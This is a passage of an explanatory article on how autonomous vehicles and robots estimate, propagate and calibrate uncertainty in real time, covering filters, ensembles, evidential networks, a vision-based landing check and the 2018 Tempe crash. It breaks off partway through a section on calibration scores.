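# How autonomous systems estimate and communicate uncertainty in real time

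## What an autonomous system can be uncertain about

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions from sensor data, without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones, warehouse robots and underwater survey vehicles. Their software turns camera images, laser returns and motion readings into estimates (a person is standing there, the road bends left) and acts on them. Some of these estimates are wrong, so before the machine has to act, engineers want a number for how wrong each one may be.

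A system's estimate of its own uncertainty can be missing or misleading. Software may assign weights to several possible answers, but it may also put nearly all the weight on one unreliable answer, and then nothing in the system indicates the problem. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that an image classifier mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

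### The loop from sensing to acting

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) at dusk, and its software makes a new decision every 100 milliseconds, or every 1.5 metres. A dark upright shape stands at the edge of the road 40 metres ahead.

In each cycle, the cameras, radar and laser scanner record the scene. Perception software uses the recordings to place a shape 40 metres away and rate it 70% likely to be a pedestrian and 30% likely to be a post. A prediction stage estimates where the shape might be over the next few seconds, including the middle of the lane if it is a pedestrian. The planner compares possible actions, such as holding speed, easing off or braking, and picks one. A low-level controller converts the choice into brake pressure and steering angle. By then the vehicle has moved 1.5 metres, new images have arrived, and the cycle repeats.

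*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, describes much the same loop for any machine in which computers steer a physical process, and stresses that uncertainty arising at one stage carries over to later stages. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two prediction-and-planning pipelines that differed in how much perceptual uncertainty they explicitly passed on. Both ran in closed loop on a driving benchmark called nuPlan, so each choice changed what the simulated car met next. The pipeline that passed on more uncertainty handled complex scenarios better.

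Developers write some parts of this loop by hand and train others on data. Low-level control usually uses equations. Perception and prediction usually use neural networks, and planning increasingly does too. Conventional designs have separately trained modules for perception, prediction and planning, whereas end-to-end designs, as *SUPER-AD* (2025) describes them, learn all three jointly in one network. A system's policy is the rule that turns its observations into its next action, whether that rule is written by hand or learned.

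A network learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of recorded examples, called the training data. Developers then score it on examples they held back, called the test data. A good score is evidence that the network will work in conditions like those in the test data, but it is little evidence about other conditions. A distribution shift is any difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. Khan and colleagues give the standard example of a vision model that learned from clear-weather images and behaves unexpectedly in fog. If the test images were also taken in clear weather, the test score would not reveal this problem.

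### Four things the car may be unsure of

The most obvious uncertainty is about the current state of the world. A car's sensors may not establish whether an object is 37 or 43 metres away, or whether it is a pedestrian or a post. A system can also be uncertain about what others will do, which even perfect sensors would not resolve. A pedestrian whose position is measured to the centimetre may still step out or wait.

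The car's model may also be wrong. Its prediction network may have been trained on adults, and the car may now encounter a child on a scooter. Planning makes such errors worse because a planner searches many candidate actions for the one with the best predicted result, and the one it picks may well be one whose result the model overrates. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (2026) gives this as the reason a robot's model of the world must include an account of where its predictions fail.

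Finally, the system may not know what its user wants. A passenger who asks for the station may mean the north entrance or the south one, and a household robot told to fetch "the cup" may find two on the table. The system can often resolve this uncertainty by asking the person, but not by measuring the street or the kitchen.

Some uncertainties don't need attention because they don't change what the system should do. If a car can't tell whether a dark shape behind a fence is a pedestrian or a post, it can drive the same way in either case. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) criticises perception research on this ground and judges an uncertainty by its effect on the plan, not by its size alone.

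### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty about any of these four subjects can also be classified by its origin. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance that more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's own ignorance, which more data of the right kind would reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary could settle only the second question.

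A single probability hides the difference. Write *Y* for the outcome and *J* for the unknown fact about the world, here which coin is on the table. The standard decomposition is

total uncertainty H(*Y*) = aleatoric part E[H(*Y* | *J*)] + epistemic part I(*J*; *Y*)

where H is entropy, measured in bits (a fair toss has one bit), E is an average over the possible values of *J*, and I is the information that knowing *J* would give about *Y*. A coin that everyone knows to be fair has one bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric. A coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds, also has one bit, all of it epistemic: a single toss reveals which coin it is. If every possible bias is equally likely, the bit splits into about 0.72 aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. The forecast is 50% heads each time.

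A coin toss is the textbook case of pure chance, though Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Laplace's demon, an imagined being that knows the position and motion of every particle, could predict it. This exception matters much more for a camera. At 40 metres in poor light, a pedestrian and a post may produce the same blur of pixels. Training the network on a million more such blurs, each correctly labelled, would teach it that, say, 70% of them are pedestrians, but it could never tell which ones. The uncertainty is therefore aleatoric as long as the camera stays the same.

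Adding a thermal camera would separate the pedestrians and posts that overlapped in the ordinary image, because pedestrians are warm and posts are not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this situation with two classes that overlap on one measurement and separate when a second is added. They also point out that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so the extra measurement lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty. The car would face less noise that training cannot remove, but it would have to learn what pedestrians look like in infrared. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, also notes that measuring additional features can reduce the supposedly irreducible aleatoric part.

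The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what is held fixed, which can include the model as well as the sensor. If a prediction model assumes that pedestrians walk in straight lines, those who turn will show up as scatter, and more data will not shrink the scatter while that assumption stands. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a disagreement over such cases. One school of thought counts the scatter as aleatoric because the chosen type of model cannot remove it, while another denies this because a better type of model could. Some uncertainty may remain with any sensor or model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) cites radioactive decay as randomness that physical law makes irreducible. Little of a car's uncertainty at dusk is of that sort, so an engineer who reports aleatoric uncertainty should state which sensors and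 model it applies to.

Uncertainty about an animal absent from the training data seems clearly epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance, but it doesn't fit the usual definition. Textbooks describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition must specify which data. In the paper's construction, every training example comes from one situation, where the labels are coin flips that carry no information about a hidden fact. The system must then predict a label in a second situation, where the hidden fact determines the label. The uncertainty about that label is one bit and entirely epistemic. No number of training examples reduces it, but a single observation from the second situation removes it.

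Young therefore divides ignorance into the part that more of the same data reduces and the part that only data from a different source can reduce. For example, adding more hours of city recordings without kangaroos won't teach a car about kangaroos. Data that rarely includes the relevant situation is almost as bad. In a version of the construction with slightly noisy labels, if one example in a million comes from that situation, at least a quarter of the original ignorance remains on average after 500,000 examples. The construction is extreme because its two situations share nothing, whereas a network that has seen deer and cattle will apply some of what it learned to kangaroos. How much it will apply is hard to know in advance, so the result is still a practical warning.

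A system also can't rely on its noise estimate to flag the animal, because a network that has learned to estimate blur in its images may report little noise in a sharp picture of a strange object. For this reason, some safety-certifiable systems in which robots work beside people add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, according to *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models*.

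### How engineers classify uncertainty

Engineers who build whole machines use longer lists. Khan and colleagues sorted their 186 studies into 16 categories, with many studies in more than one. The largest category, with 89 studies, covers uncertainty about safety and specification, meaning whether the requirements are right and whether the evidence shows the machine meets them. Uncertainty about the environment and uncertainty about the model each appear in 53 studies, and aleatoric uncertainty appears in 48. Timing and communication appear in 40, limited computing resources in 24, observability (what the sensors can and cannot reveal) in 22, and human behaviour and preferences in 21.

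The counts are not a ranking of dangers, because they depend on where the survey looked. It drew mainly on software-engineering and industrial journals, one of which supplied 72 of the 186 studies, and its list of venues included no conference devoted to robotics or computer vision. Doubt about sensor readings would surely rank higher in a sample from those fields. The prominence of safety and specification is still informative, because it reflects uncertainty that the people deciding whether to release the car must deal with and that the car's software does not represent at all.

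A second, more practical classification comes from *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026), which draws on a survey of practitioners working with four robots and on suggestions from large language models that the practitioners checked. It describes each uncertainty along 12 dimensions. One is whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic, and others include how long it lasts, how severe its consequences are and how it spreads between components. These other dimensions may well be more useful to someone who has to repair a robot.

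### Where the system may operate, and who catches its mistakes

Developers can avoid much distribution shift by restricting where the machine goes. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is designed to work. A car's domain might be mapped city streets below 60 km/h without snow or thick fog. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 workshop, Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) observe that most deployed autonomous systems run under such constraints, which they regard as often deliberate and appropriate, and that many are reliable only within them. The boundary adds its own uncertainty, because the car has to judge when mist has become thick fog using the imperfect sensors it drives with.

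A system that cannot continue, because it has crossed the boundary or developed a fault, needs to enter a stable state called a minimal risk condition, such as being parked at the roadside. This state is harder for a drone to reach, because a drone falls if it stops acting. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on inspection drones in underground mines that centred on having the drone retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as loss of signal.

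Who carries out this fallback depends on the type of automation. With driver assistance, the car may steer and brake, but a human supervises throughout and is responsible for noticing errors. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard scale for road vehicles, reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request. In driverless operation, no one in the vehicle has that duty, and the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, perhaps with advice from a remote human. Uncertainty estimates therefore matter more in a driverless car than in an assisted one, because the system relies partly on them to keep errors from causing crashes.

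On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The systems must drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The regulation can still be blocked during a six-month period running into 2027, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

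### What "in real time" adds

A medical laboratory that is unsure about a scan can wait for a second opinion, but the car at dusk gets closer to the shape while it waits. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. From 40 metres away, it therefore has 21.25 metres to spare, or 14 decision cycles, before it can no longer stop short of the shape. If the distance estimate may be off by 3 metres, a cautious planner has to assume 37 metres, which leaves 12 cycles. This calculation omits the delay before the brakes take effect, which would reduce the number further.

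Estimates also become outdated. A distance computed from an image 100 milliseconds old is 1.5 metres too long by the time the planner reads it. Software can correct for the car's own movement, which it measures well, but it can only estimate how the pedestrian has moved since the image was taken.

The two kinds of uncertainty behave differently over those 14 cycles. Blur shrinks as the car approaches, because the shape covers four times as many pixels at 20 metres as at 40, so slowing down and looking again is sensible. But if the shape is an animal unlike anything in the training data, a sharper view may add nothing, and the car would do better to use the cycles to brake or steer clear. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent that must decide at once. It does matter to an agent that can delay or gather information, and this car can do both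 for about 1.4 seconds.

Estimating uncertainty also takes time, on a computer that has to fit in the vehicle and share its power supply. If one pass through the perception network takes 30 milliseconds, running five in sequence to measure how much the answers vary takes 150, and by then the next decision is overdue. Faster methods exist. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* builds on an estimator of human body pose that returns both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from a single pass in 11.6 milliseconds, during which the car would travel 17 centimetres.

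## Estimating uncertainty before the next action is due

Bayesian filtering is the least computationally demanding way to keep a running estimate and its likely error. A filter keeps an estimate, predicts how it will change by the next cycle, and corrects the prediction when a new measurement arrives. The most common version, the Kalman filter, describes each quantity by a mean and a variance, which is the average squared error. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation.

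### Combining a prediction with a reading

Suppose the car's filter predicts an obstacle 20 metres ahead with a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2 metres. A laser reading then gives 17 metres with a variance of 1. The filter moves its estimate towards the reading by a fraction called the gain:

gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 20 + 0.8 × (17 − 20) = 17.6 metres

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

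The result is closer to the reading because the reading had the smaller variance. Over the next 100 milliseconds the car travels 1.5 metres, so the filter predicts a distance of 16.1 metres. The obstacle may also have moved, so the filter adds some variance, say 0.2, bringing the total to 1.0. Another reading with a variance of 1 would then halve the estimate's variance. These calculations need only a handful of multiplications and take a tiny fraction of the cycle.

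The new variance does not depend on the reading. A reading of 12 metres would have moved the estimate to 13.6 metres, again with a variance of 0.8, even though the reading and the prediction were 8 metres apart. An 8-metre gap is about 3.6 times the gap's expected standard deviation (the square root of 4 + 1), and chance alone would produce one that large roughly once in 3,000 cycles. Engineers therefore often add a test that rejects readings too far from the prediction.

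A Kalman filter also assumes Gaussian white noise of known variance, as Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. "White" means that each error is independent of the one before. After ten readings of a stationary obstacle, each with a variance of 1, the estimate from the filter in the example would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 metres. If a misaligned sensor put the same 1-metre error into all ten readings, the filter would still report a standard deviation of about 0.3 metres, even though its estimate would be off by about a metre.

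### Networks that output a variance

The filter needs a variance for every reading. The maker of a laser scanner can measure one in advance, but the error of a network that judges distance from an image changes with the image. Such a network can output two numbers, a distance and a standard deviation σ. Nobody can label a photograph with the correct σ, so developers train the network with a penalty in which σ appears twice:

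penalty = error² / (2σ²) + log σ

If the network is wrong by 2 metres, a σ of 1 gives a penalty of 2.00, a σ of 2 gives 1.19 and a σ of 4 gives 1.51. The penalty is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so over many images the network learns to output a large σ where it tends to be wrong. Outputting σ requires only one small additional layer.

This σ covers the kinds of noise present in the training images. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) tested networks on images from a different source than their training data. The learned noise estimate did not rise on these images, but a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty rose considerably.

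### Ensembles and the entropy decomposition

An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. The members of a deep ensemble are neural networks with the same architecture but different random starting values. Training brings all their outputs closer to the right answers on the training examples but doesn't force them to agree elsewhere, so they tend to disagree on inputs unlike those examples.

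When an ensemble estimates a distance, its total variance is the average of its members' variances plus the variance of their means. If five members estimate that an object is 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 metres away, each with a variance of 1, the total is 1 + 2 = 3.

For a classification, the same idea uses entropy:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The decomposition is the same as in the coin example, except that the unknown fact is which member is right. If every member gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the total is one bit. Each member's entropy is also one bit, so the whole bit counts as noise. If half the members output 0 and half output 1, the average and the total are unchanged, but each member has zero entropy, so the whole bit counts as disagreement.

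Real cases mix noise and disagreement. If five ensemble members output 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, their average is 0.7, the same as for the dark shape at dusk. The total uncertainty is 0.88 bits, of which 0.76 comes from noise and 0.12 from disagreement between the members.

Running five networks in sequence, at 30 milliseconds each, takes 150 milliseconds, during which a system moving at 15 metres per second travels 2.25 metres. Running them in parallel avoids the added delay but needs about five times the computing capacity and memory.

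Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in a network at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, repeated passes over the same image give different answers, and the spread of those answers serves as the uncertainty estimate. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), developers can add the method to a finished network, but it often underestimates epistemic uncertainty, and its results depend on the dropout rate and the architecture.

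*Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) compares dropout with a deep ensemble on fluid flow. Dropout reported more uncertainty than the ensemble where uncertainty was low, and less in one region where it was high. In a vehicle, this pattern would mean needless caution in easy scenes and too little in some hard ones. The ensemble's advantage may arise because separately trained networks make less correlated errors than variants of one network, an explanation that *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) attributes to earlier work by Fort and colleagues.

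### Estimates from a single pass

Several methods estimate uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, using a single pass through one network. They mostly use the network's features, the numbers in its last hidden layer that summarise the image.

Feature-density methods record the features of the training images and fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class. When a new image arrives, the system calculates the density of training features around the new image's features, and a low density signals an unfamiliar input. But a network trained only to distinguish pedestrians from posts may give a kangaroo, which is upright and about as tall as a person, the features of a pedestrian. The density is then high, and the system fails to flag the kangaroo as unfamiliar.

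Distance-aware networks are designed to prevent this. The best known is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It limits how much each layer can distort the distances between inputs, so that dissimilar images keep dissimilar features. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from its training data.

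A third approach, the last-layer Laplace approximation, estimates how precisely the training data determined the weights of the final layer. Suppose that layer has two features. Thousands of training images contained the first, so its weight has a variance of 0.01, but few contained the second, so its weight has a variance of 1. An image with feature values of 2 and 0 gives an output variance of 2² × 0.01 = 0.04, while one with values of 0 and 2 gives 2² × 1 = 4. The method treats all the earlier layers as certain, so it can't account for errors in the features.

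Developers can also train an ensemble and then distil it, which means training one network to reproduce the spread of the members' answers. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, trained each member on a different random subset of the data. On two standard collections of small photographs, the distilled networks flagged unfamiliar images and their own mistakes better than the other single-pass methods tested, most clearly on the collection with 100 classes. Distillation moves the extra computation from driving to training. However, the single network learns the ensemble's disagreement only on the images used for distillation, so it may not reproduce that disagreement on very different images.

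Evidential deep learning uses a single network instead of an ensemble. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and the standard formula adds 1 to each amount. Evidence of 6 for a pedestrian and 2 for a post becomes 7 and 3, which gives a 70% probability of a pedestrian. The uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum of the adjusted amounts, here 2/10 = 0.2. Evidence of 69 and 29 also gives a 70% probability, but with an uncertainty of 0.02.

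### What the methods cost to run

For a network that takes 30 milliseconds per pass, the costs compare as follows.

| Method | Passes per estimate | Time | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output, evidential output, distilled ensemble | 1 | 30 ms | 0.45 m |
| SNGP, feature density, last-layer Laplace | 1, plus a small calculation | slightly over 30 ms | about 0.5 m |
| Five-member ensemble, in sequence | 5 | 150 ms | 2.25 m |
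| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 10 | 300 ms | 4.5 m |

Developers can reduce the time dropout takes by applying it only near the end of the network. If all ten passes share the first 27 milliseconds of work and repeat only the last 3, the total falls to 57 milliseconds.

Whether Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble is slower depends on how many dropout passes and ensemble members the developer chooses. In the benchmark tables of *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library for these methods, Monte Carlo dropout needs 10 times the computation of a plain network and a deep ensemble needs 4 times. A packed ensemble, which fits several small networks inside one of ordinary size, needs about 1% more than the plain network. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of blood-vessel images, a five-member ensemble took roughly four times as long as a single dropout model.

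Absolute timings are harder to transfer between systems. The fluid-flow study computed 225 trajectories with 50 dropout samples each in under 400 milliseconds, which is fast for so many samples but would take up four of the car's decision cycles. None of these figures comes from a vehicle's own computer, which has less memory and power to spare and runs other software at the same time. On the smallest devices, a method may need too much memory to run at all. *TCUQ* (2025), which compares methods on microcontrollers, uses five-member ensembles as a baseline and reports "out of memory" where one doesn't fit.

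### A vision-based landing system

Valentin and colleagues combined a variance output with a separate consistency check in a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image of the runway. A neural network locates the runway's four corners in the image. Software then uses the runway's real dimensions to calculate the camera position and orientation from which the corners would appear in those places.

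For each corner, the network produces a coarse grid of scores and converts them to weights that add up to 1. The corner's position is the weighted average of the grid positions. For example, weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on columns 10, 11 and 12 put the corner at column 11.1, so the estimate can fall between columns. The network also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate, trained with a penalty much like the one above. When the software calculates the aircraft's position, it gives less weight to corners with large standard deviations.

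The training set had 10,093 images and the validation set 1,261. With three standard networks as the base, the average error was 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels, compared with 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels for the same networks with a conventional output layer. All the models ran at 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop, or about 17 to 33 milliseconds per image. An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second would fly 1.2 to 2.3 metres in that time. The standard deviations were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest enlarging them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

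A network can report small standard deviations and still be badly wrong on unfamiliar images, so the system also checks the network's output. It adapts a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to find a faulty satellite signal. Four corners with two coordinates each give eight measurements, and the check is possible because this is two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation. The software finds the best-fitting position and orientation, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares these points with the network's output. It divides each mismatch by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the standard deviations are right, the sum averages about 2 and exceeds 13.8 only once in a thousand images. A much larger sum means that no plausible aircraft position fits the corners, and the system rejects the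 network's output.

To test the check, Valentin and colleagues moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's output, copying a mistake that the network sometimes made. The sums for these altered cases were clearly separate from those for normal cases.

The test used only one type of artificial fault, and the fault was large. The check also gets weaker when the corner errors are correlated. If a knocked camera shifted all four corners in the same direction, a slightly different aircraft position would fit them well and the sum would stay small. The experiments also started from images already cropped around the runway, so the accuracy figures don't cover finding it. Valentin and colleagues call for further validation on real-world images. Even so, the check catches errors that can't be detected from the network's output alone, because it compares that output with the independently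 known shape of the runway.

### Whether estimators can separate noise from ignorance

A car that could distinguish blur from ignorance could determine whether slowing down for a second look was likely to help. Most of the methods above estimate each kind of uncertainty separately or estimate only ignorance, but researchers disagree about whether these estimates measure what their names suggest.

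The sharpest criticism concerns evidential networks. Their training labels record what an object was but not how much evidence the image contained, so the network has to get the amount of evidence from somewhere else. Shen and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of these methods, it comes from a setting that the developer chooses. With ideal training, the output for each class is 1 + *ν* × (the true frequency of that class), where *ν* is the inverse of that setting. If 70% of blurs like the one at dusk are pedestrians, a *ν* of 10 gives outputs of 8 and 4 and an uncertainty of 0.17, while a *ν* of 100 gives 71 and 31 and an uncertainty of 0.02. The formula does not include the number of training examples, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink as that number grows.

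Their experiments agreed with the theorem. As the training set grew, test accuracy rose but the epistemic estimate hardly changed, and the aleatoric estimate varied with the developer's setting. Earlier critics had reached a similar conclusion about the epistemic estimate, but Shen and colleagues found an error in the critics' proof, so the newer theorem gives the criticism stronger support. Evidential networks do often flag unfamiliar images well. Shen and colleagues explain this by showing that the networks' training closely resembles that of a known type of detector for unfamiliar inputs, with the total evidence acting as a familiarity score.

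Experiments published before these proofs were more encouraging. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) used an artificial dataset that was noisiest in the middle, where examples were available, and presented the separate estimates there as evidence that the method could tell noise from ignorance. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) trained 100 networks and found that, taken together, they estimated higher epistemic uncertainty where data were sparse. However, this pattern depended strongly on the size of the dataset, and some of the networks did not show it, so a developer who installs a single network in a car can't be sure that it will.

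More recent defences give up part of the original claim. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interprets the output as "distributional" uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the class probabilities for a given input when the network's weights are taken as fixed, and accepts that it does not fall to zero with unlimited data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to search-engine clicks, treats it as a useful heuristic and relies on additional training measures to keep the spread from collapsing. This is reasonable for a system that only needs to rank inputs by familiarity, but it doesn't justify using the number in a braking calculation or to decide whether more training data would help.

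Ensembles have a better record, but the decomposition can mislead there too. Suppose five networks are given an image of an animal that was not in their training data, and each outputs 0.5. The formula gives one bit of noise and no disagreement, the same result as for an image too blurred to classify, even though the uncertainty comes from a gap in training. Disagreement reveals such gaps only if the networks' outputs differ on unfamiliar inputs.

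*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) found that the two estimates influenced each other in all kinds of models, though ensembles separated them best. On ImageNet-1k, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that even deep ensembles failed to separate the two. These results may be compatible, since ensembles could do best in a small comparison and still do poorly on a hard task. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) proposes testing separation directly by changing the noise in the data while holding ignorance constant, then doing the reverse, and checking whether only the matching estimate changes.

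None of these comparisons has a correct answer to check against. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) provides one by taking the inputs from 13 real datasets and generating the outputs from known random processes. This made it possible to calculate which underlying functions remained plausible after a given set of examples, and how far a trained model's prediction was likely to be from the truth.

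Epistemic uncertainty can be defined as the variance among plausible functions plus the squared difference between the model's prediction and their average. For example, suppose the plausible functions estimate an object's distance as 40 metres on average, with a variance of 4, and measurement noise has a variance of 1. A model that predicts 43 metres is off the average by 3, which adds 3² = 9 to the expected squared error. The total is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, of which 13 is epistemic. If the members of an ensemble all shared this bias and predicted 43 metres, they would show no disagreement despite this epistemic uncertainty.

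Of the 17 methods tested, SNGP and another technique based on Gaussian processes came closest to the correct values. Most of the others tracked the spread of plausible functions better than the full error, because they missed the model's own bias. The tests used tables of numbers, so the ranking may not hold for camera images, and one of the three families of random processes was a Gaussian process, which may have favoured the top two methods. The finding about bias probably applies to images too, because comparing a model only with slight variations of itself cannot reveal an error they all share. Missing this bias distorts the total uncertainty as well as its split into types, so a planner that uses only the total can still leave too small a margin.

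### How uncertainty gets lost: the Tempe crash

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if the next module receives it. Suppose a perception module rates an object 51% likely to be a vehicle and 49% likely to be a bicycle, but passes on only the more likely label. If the figures are 49% and 51% in the next cycle, the label changes from vehicle to bicycle even though the evidence has barely changed. Any software that treats vehicles and bicycles differently will suddenly behave as if a new object had appeared.

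On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second) when its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, roughly 107 metres away.

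| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
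| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and could assume that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. None of these predictions had the woman walking across the road, although the sensors tracked her until the crash.

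The discarded history would have helped show that the person was crossing. If each position reading has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, two readings 0.1 seconds apart give a speed with a standard deviation of 1.4 metres per second. That is as large as a normal walking speed, so the readings can't distinguish someone crossing from someone standing still. Taking the two readings a second apart reduces the standard deviation to 0.14 metres per second, which makes the crossing obvious. In the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the final classification, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 6 metres. A filter could have estimated that sideways movement without knowing what the object was.

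After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, a goal the earlier version did not consider. In Uber's simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version classified her correctly from the start, so the simulation can't show how much keeping the history would have helped by itself. The NTSB also stressed the operator's inattention. She was streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had 2 to 4 seconds to react.

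When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 23 metres left. It needed about 27 to stop at its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, not counting the time the brakes take to reach full force. Braking at once could still have reduced the speed of the impact, but Uber had been worried about false alarms and had designed the system to hold back braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when that second began, and it would not brake hard afterwards if it could no longer avoid the collision. Uber later removed the delay and allowed hard braking to soften a crash, and it reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms.

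## Whether stated confidence matches the error rate

An uncertainty estimate can reach the planner intact and still be too high or too low. A single case rarely reveals this. If a car estimates a 70% chance that a shape is a pedestrian and it turns out to be a post, the estimate may still have been right, since three in ten such shapes should not be pedestrians. Engineers therefore collect many cases with the same stated confidence and calculate the fraction that were correct. A system is calibrated if that fraction matches the confidence, so that 90% of detections made at 90% confidence are correct.

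The same idea applies to ranges. A 90% interval for distance is calibrated if it contains the true distance in 90% of cases. A network that outputs a standard deviation of 1 metre implies a 90% interval of 1.64 metres on either side. If its errors really have a standard deviation of 1.2 metres, the interval contains the true distance only 83% of the time. Engineers can compare intended and actual coverage at every level from 0 to 100% and average the gaps, a measure called the miscalibration area. (Methods that guarantee a chosen coverage are the subject of the next section.)

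A robot's stated confidence is often its estimate of the probability that it will complete a whole task. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call a robot calibrated if it completes 80% of the trials in which its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups cases into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each bin, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 invented detections.

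| Confidence | Detections | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 50% | 10 points | 2.0 | 0.260 |
| 80% | 300 | 75% | 5 points | 1.5 | 0.190 |
| 95% | 500 | 90% | 5 points | 2.5 | 0.093 |
| All | 1,000 | 77.5% | | **6.0 points** | **0.155** |

The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the detection was correct and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A correct detection at 95% confidence adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum being averaged, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 90% scores 0.25.

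For a group of cases with confidence *c*, of which a share *p* is correct, the Brier score is

(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

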